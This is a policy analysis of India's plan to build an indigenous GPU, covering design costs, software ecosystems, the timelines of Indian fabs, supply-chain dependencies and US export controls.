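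Kotasthane prefers to reduce everyone's dependence on CUDA. He wants India to fund open-source software that sits between PyTorch and the chip, such as TVM, MLIR and ONNX Runtime. These projects turn a model into a common intermediate form, and a separate back end for each chip turns that form into instructions. C-DAC would then have to write and tune only the back end for its own chip, and could leave much of the rest to a shared project. He expects this to cost little compared with factory subsidies. Takshashila Institution's *The Case for Open Compute Architecture* (2026) proposes that publicly funded computing clusters use software that works on any maker's hardware. India could start on both proposals before it has a chip, and they would make it easier for Indian users to change suppliers even if the GPU never appeared.

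### A cheaper chip and a guaranteed buyer

The supporters' best reply on cost is to design for an older process than 2nm. SemiAnalysis, which worked with several chip start-ups, reported in about 2022 that the start-ups had produced leading-edge designs on TSMC's 7nm process for $50 million to $75 million each, including software and tape-out. C-DAC could pay for two such projects and have at least $50 million left for software and corrections. Costs vary widely by type of chip, and a GPU needs more software than most. But companies actually spent these sums, and they are a better guide to the cost of a modest GPU than IBS's model of a large 2nm chip.

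The government could also promise to buy the chips. C-DAC had 7,500 Rudra servers running or in production in late 2025. If it built as many again, with two Indian GPUs in each, it would need 15,000 chips. A $200 million design would then add about $13,000 to the cost of each chip, and a $725 million design would add about $48,000, which is more than many buyers pay for a complete Nvidia GPU. Supercomputers alone could therefore support only a chip that is relatively inexpensive to design.

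The IndiaAI Mission would make a better anchor customer, since its pool holds more than 45,000 GPUs. Spread over that many chips, the design cost would fall to about $4,400 per chip for the cheaper project and $16,000 for the more expensive one. At present the mission helps Nvidia instead. It gave Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up that trains language models, access to 4,096 H100s with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (about $11.5 million). Kumar objects that engineers trained on these machines learn CUDA, and that the mission has not committed to buying Indian hardware. He accepts that Indian companies need Nvidia chips now, because models like Sarvam's would not exist without them. The government could keep the subsidy and reserve a share of future purchases for Indian chips that pass a performance test.

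Restrictions on Nvidia have probably helped Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, by protecting its home market. In 2025 the Chinese government told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. Moore Threads' sales in the first half of 2026 were $257 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and its losses had almost disappeared, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Indian companies can still buy Nvidia's chips, so they have less reason to put up with a newcomer's faults.

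### How much AI could help

AI is the newest reason to think the old cost estimates are too high. Engineers already use it to choose between chip layouts, since software can score each candidate for speed, power and area. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI coding agent, had made an important routine for training its Gemini models run 23 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve also found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so these results probably understate what C-DAC's engineers could do with the tools available in late 2026.

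AI is particularly well suited to writing software for a new GPU, because a program can time each routine and check its answers against a trusted version's. The AI can then try thousands of variations without a person checking each one. AlphaEvolve, however, was improving code for chips that already worked. On a new chip, a wrong answer might come from the routine, the compiler or the hardware, and engineers would have to work out which.

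AI could save a lot of money, but it may not be enough for a 2nm chip. If AI halved both software and verification costs in the IBS estimate, the total would fall from $725 million to $491 million. If it halved only software costs, and we included the earlier allowance for borrowed blocks, the total would be about $260 million. That is close enough to C-DAC's budget that the 2nm plan no longer looks absurd on cost alone, though it excludes licence fees and the cost of any major mistake.

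India's rivals have the same tools, which matters more if India wants to keep up with the leading chips than if it wants to build a chip of fixed complexity. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year while designers' productivity grows by 20 per cent. At those rates, a chip of fixed complexity would take about 31 per cent less work after two years, but one that keeps up with the leaders would take 56 per cent more. Faster progress in AI would reduce the work in both cases, but it would also let Nvidia's much larger teams move further ahead.

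### A working GPU or a match for Nvidia

To have a working GPU by late 2028, the government would need to settle the specification within months and choose a process node between 7nm and 28nm. C-DAC would need a tested core to start from and a short list of models the chip must run well. It could then write fast routines for those models first and let other work run slowly. A budget of $100 million to $200 million looks reasonable if some of it goes to software after the chip arrives.

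Matching Nvidia would require a permanent programme. The industry is already ahead of the forecast behind C-DAC's choice of 2nm. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors across 12 chips made at 2nm and 3nm. An Indian 2nm GPU in 2030 would arrive about four years after it, when Nvidia and AMD would be selling newer designs. Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about $200 million every six days.

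India could afford a serious attempt, though not one on Nvidia's scale. Matching Moore Threads' 2024 spending for five years would cost about $950 million, or 6 per cent of the outlay for Semicon 2.0. The government has not announced that much funding, and it would have to keep funding the work through several generations of chips that few customers wanted.

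## Would a chip made abroad reduce India's dependence?

An Indian-designed GPU made in a foreign fab would make India less dependent on Nvidia. It would do much less to protect the country from a US export ban or a crisis in Taiwan, because India would still need American design software and, most likely, a Taiwanese fab.

### Three meanings of "indigenous"

Officials may call a chip indigenous because Indians designed it, an Indian organisation owns it or a factory in India made it. C-DAC's THEJAS64 processor meets all three criteria, and was made at the government's laboratory in Mohali. THEJAS32 meets the first two, but it was made at a fab in Malaysia. In its loosest sense, the word covers chips whose only connection to India is the work of Indian engineers. A slide in the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026), from the day the cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, reads "2 nm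 chips are now designed in India". The best-known of these chips belongs to Qualcomm, an American company, and no Indian fab could make it.

Designing a chip in India builds skills there, whoever owns the result. Indian ownership means that no foreign company can withdraw the product or decide who may buy it. India would still need a factory at home in case a foreign government or a war stopped shipments. The GPU reported at C-DAC would be designed and owned in India but made abroad.

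### What Indian fabs will be able to make

Tata Electronics is building India's first large commercial fab at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC). According to PMIndia, the investment is ₹91,000 crore, nearly $11 billion, and the planned capacity is 50,000 wafers a month.

Tata originally aimed to start commercial production by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Vaishnaw, the IT minister, gave a new date of mid-2028. The fab will make chips at 28nm to 110nm, and 28nm is the most advanced process in the agreement with PSMC. Tata's annual report had presented 28nm as the starting point, but the company now says it always meant to begin with 55nm and 90nm. Its reply in Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip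 Fab with 90nm Technology* gives no date for 28nm. WebIndia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Tata's leaders said construction was well advanced and the project was on track, though they can only have meant the revised schedule.

Dholera could eventually make a modest AI chip. Google used a 28nm process for its first AI accelerator, which it installed in its data centres in 2015. That chip could do 92 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, about a twentieth of what Nvidia's H100 can do, and its memory was about a hundred times slower. Google used it widely to run trained models, but it could not train them. An Indian chip of this kind would be useful for cameras, factories or small language models. Dholera could not make one by November 2028 unless Tata introduced 28nm within months of opening the plant.

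India will need a foreign fab into the 2030s to make anything close to Nvidia's current chips. Vaishnaw's targets are to manufacture at 3nm by 2032 and at 2nm by 2035, according to Outlook Business. If C-DAC finished a 2nm design in 2030, it would have to make the chip abroad for five years, even if India met both targets.

*Future of India's Semiconductor Industry*, published in May 2026 by the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, sets out a more cautious plan. Most of the logic fabs it proposes would work at 28nm to 65nm. It recommends only one fab at 14nm to 7nm, mainly for strategic needs "rather than volume parity". It advises India not to compete in advanced wafers and to concentrate on packaging, design and materials. Krishnan, the civil servant behind the 24-month GPU target, wrote one of the forewords and welcomed the plan on behalf of his ministry.

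A fab typically takes four or five years to begin production, by NITI Aayog's estimate, so a 3nm plant for 2032 would need approval by about 2028. Japan offers some hope that a country can skip several generations of chip technology. Its government has given about $6 billion to Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2nm chips by 2027 with technology from IBM. But Rapidus could recruit from an industry with decades of experience, and its subsidy equals about 40 per cent of the budget for Semicon 2.0.

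### Who controls each step

A fab is only one of the foreign suppliers an advanced Indian GPU would need.

| Step | Main suppliers | What India has in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Subsidised access to foreign tools |
| Ready-made design blocks | Arm and Imagination (UK), Synopsys and Cadence (US) | Its own RISC-V processor cores |
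| Manufacturing at 7nm or below | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | Nothing at these nodes |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | No production |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel and Amkor (US) | Plants for simpler packaging |

Electronic design automation (EDA) software is the earliest point at which another country could stop the project. Siemens' chip-design business is largely the former Mentor Graphics, an American company, so US officials have influence over all three EDA suppliers. In May 2025 they told the companies to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later during trade talks. Bibhudatta Sahoo, the computer scientist who doubted India's readiness for a GPU, told ThePrint that engineers were trying open-source tools such as OpenROAD, Magic and KLayout,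 but that these were not yet good enough for production at advanced nodes. The Indian government had supplied EDA tools to 105 start-ups and 315 colleges by July 2026. This helps Indians learn to design chips, but it also trains them on software that a foreign government could cut off.

RISC-V reduces dependence on Arm but does not remove the need for licensed blocks. The circuits that link a GPU to its HBM and to other GPUs are hard to design and specific to a foundry's process, so most small companies buy them. Synopsys and Cadence are leading sellers, and could supply both the chip-design tools and some of the most difficult parts of the chip.

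C-DAC would also have to compete for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM, and Nvidia is their most important customer. An order of HBM for 45,000 Indian GPUs, enough to match the IndiaAI Mission's whole pool, would be tiny compared with Nvidia's. Micron's plant in Gujarat, which began commercial production in February 2026, only packages and tests ordinary memory chips from wafers made elsewhere.

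Packaging is the step India could start doing domestically soonest. Kaynes and CG Semi opened plants in March and July 2026, and Tata is building another in Assam. A large AI chip needs more precise work than these plants were built for, because the processor and the HBM sit side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. NITI Aayog proposes a national centre with pilot lines for this kind of packaging in the next three to five years. If that succeeds, India could package processors from Taiwan with memory from South Korea, though either supplier could still halt production by withholding its part.

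Even the fab in Dholera, Gujarat, will rely on imports. Its manufacturing process comes from PSMC and its printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. Japan's Sumitomo Chemical is to supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print patterns on wafers. NITI Aayog wants India to negotiate emergency clauses with its partners so that suppliers keep servicing machines during a political dispute. A local fab would still be harder to cut off than a foreign one, because machines already in Gujarat could run for a while without outside help.

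### How US export rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan

The US can restrict a chip that no American company designed, made or sold, because its foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. According to Compute Law Blog, the version for AI chips applies if a chip is powerful enough, its makers relied on particular American software, technology or equipment, and it is going to a destination or use on the US government's list. A chip designed with Synopsys software and made by TSMC in Taiwan would normally meet the technology condition.

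US officials score a chip for export controls by multiplying its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 does about 989 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The controls cover any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and very dense chips that score 1,600 or more. An Indian GPU would therefore reach the main limit at about 30 per cent of the H100's speed. A GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's speed would fall below both limits, but it would be a poor substitute for the chips India fears losing.

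The rule can take effect quickly, as it did for Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019. In August 2022 Biren presented the BR100, a GPU with about the same peak speed as the H100. Biren owned the design, and TSMC made the chip on a 7nm process. On 7 October the US announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China, and before the end of the month TSMC had stopped making Biren's advanced chips. TSMC had not yet established whether they exceeded the limits, but it had far more to lose from breaking US law than from dropping one small customer.

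The limits at that time also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Biren slowed its links. In October 2023 the US dropped that test and added Biren and Moore Threads to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

Biren survived, and it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Owning the design helped, since it still had engineers, software and plans it could adapt. But Chinese designers could also turn to SMIC, a domestic foundry already making some 7nm chips. An Indian company in the same position would have no fab at home.

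India is far less likely than China to face such a ban, because the US treats India as a partner and China as a military rival under an arms embargo. The case is evidence of what the US could do to an Indian chip, but there is very little in it to suggest whether the US would want to.

### The rules for India in late 2026

The US came closest to restricting India's supply in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which put India in the middle of three tiers of countries. A company in India could buy roughly 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence, and the US set a ceiling of about 50,000 H100-class chips for each middle-tier country through 2027. The IndiaAI Mission's pool of 45,000 chips would have nearly reached that ceiling by itself, although many of them are less powerful. Large data-centre operators could apply for a separate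 allowance. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* concludes that Indian firms could still have obtained all the chips they needed, but that the rule would have discouraged future investment and talent.

The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule worldwide. An Indian GPU above the limit would have needed US permission, or an exemption, to be shipped from TSMC's fab to a data centre in Mumbai. India proposed the GPU as its answer to the restriction, which a C-DAC official called a "wake-up call", but the restriction would also have applied to the GPU.

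In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the department had not formally rescinded the rule, although many accounts treat the matter as closed. The department had not issued a replacement by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Indian buyers were free of the restrictions in practice because of an enforcement decision, which a later administration could reverse.

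The US then tightened its controls on other countries. A new rule requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). India is not on the list. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). US officials want to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes closer scrutiny of the companies that run those data centres.

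India's main assurance is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI and its supply chains, which India signed on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). The two governments also announced an AI Opportunity Partnership, which NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact to Shape Global Tech Order* describes as building on the declaration's principles. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, considers the declaration a complete reversal of the diffusion rule because it promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and attaches no licence requirement. The US now has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since it wants American products in Indian data centres before Chinese ones.

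But Pax Silica is not binding, as *India Joins Pax Silica* in India's World notes. Singapore was a founding signatory, and less than a year later it was on the list of countries that need licences. Membership evidently does not protect a country once the US suspects that chips are being diverted to China. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the US, and he thinks American diplomats should promise not to withdraw technology arbitrarily.

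### What India would gain by owning the design

In October 2026 Vaishnaw said that India was seeking domestic capability in strategically important sectors, not complete self-sufficiency, according to Business Today's *We in India are thinking at least 20 years ahead* (2026). This is a sensible standard, because no country makes every part of an advanced chip alone. It suits radar, missile and railway chips, many of which can use the older processes planned for Dholera, better than it suits AI GPUs. Vaishnaw wants India to be able to design and make the chips for 70 to 75 per cent of domestic applications by 2029, a target it could reach while importing every GPU in its data centres.

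C-DAC's history offers the best support for his argument. In the late 1980s the US refused to sell India one of the more powerful Cray supercomputers. The Indian government founded C-DAC in response, and in 1991 the centre unveiled PARAM 8000, a supercomputer with processors from the British company Inmos. Indian scientists got a supercomputer despite the US refusal, even though its chips were foreign. But the Inmos processors were ordinary commercial parts, whereas an advanced GPU needs some of the most tightly controlled technology in the world.

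Owning a GPU design would still give India a second source of chips if Nvidia raised its prices or served other customers first. Nvidia chooses its customers carefully. Sunil Gupta, the head of the Indian data-centre company Yotta, told ThePrint that Nvidia had assessed Yotta's power supply, network and experience before approaching it. C-DAC could choose to sell first to Indian universities or the armed forces. Having a usable alternative could also help Indian buyers negotiate with Nvidia.

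A chip made abroad would help India much less in negotiations with the US government. China's progress with its own chips may have contributed to the American decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. If so, China had leverage because it could make its chips at home. India could not credibly threaten to switch to a GPU that the US could block at the same time as Nvidia's.

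Security is a stronger reason to own the design. American lawmakers have proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location, and a buyer of a finished GPU cannot easily find out what else its built-in software can do. C-DAC could inspect its own code, hold the keys that authorise updates and leave out any remote off switch. It would still have to trust licensed blocks that it could not fully inspect, and it would need to test sample chips for tampering during manufacture. For military or intelligence work, this control may justify a slower and more expensive chip.

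India could also move the design to another fab, for example from TSMC to Samsung. A new layout, new masks and another round of tests would probably take at least a year. The move would help if TSMC had no spare capacity or a conflict closed its factories, but it would not avoid a US ban, because Samsung and Intel also depend on American technology. For a short embargo, a stockpile would be cheaper than a second design, since GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep working.

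### Making Nvidia's hardware in India

When Vaishnaw met Nvidia's staff in January 2026, they also discussed making Nvidia's own devices in India. He cited DGX Spark, a small computer that runs AI models without an internet connection, and suggested using it in railways, shipping, hospitals and schools, according to Outlook Business. Nvidia and the ministry do not appear to have since announced an agreement to make the device in India or to develop a sovereign GPU together.

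Such a deal would be much quicker than designing a GPU, and buyers would get hardware that already works with CUDA. But TSMC makes the main chip in DGX Spark at 3nm, so an Indian factory would only assemble the computer around an imported part. Nvidia would keep the design and decide which products India could make. The device also could not replace a data-centre GPU. Its memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second, so a 70-gigabyte language model would produce fewer than four words or parts of words a second for a single user.

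More than a decade of assembling phones has brought India jobs, suppliers and exports, but the processors inside the phones still come from abroad. According to the Press Information Bureau, 99.2 per cent of the phones in use in India were made there, and the number of phone and component factories grew from about two in 2014 to more than 300 in 2026. Yet imports still meet 90 to 95 per cent of India's demand for chips, according to NITI Aayog.
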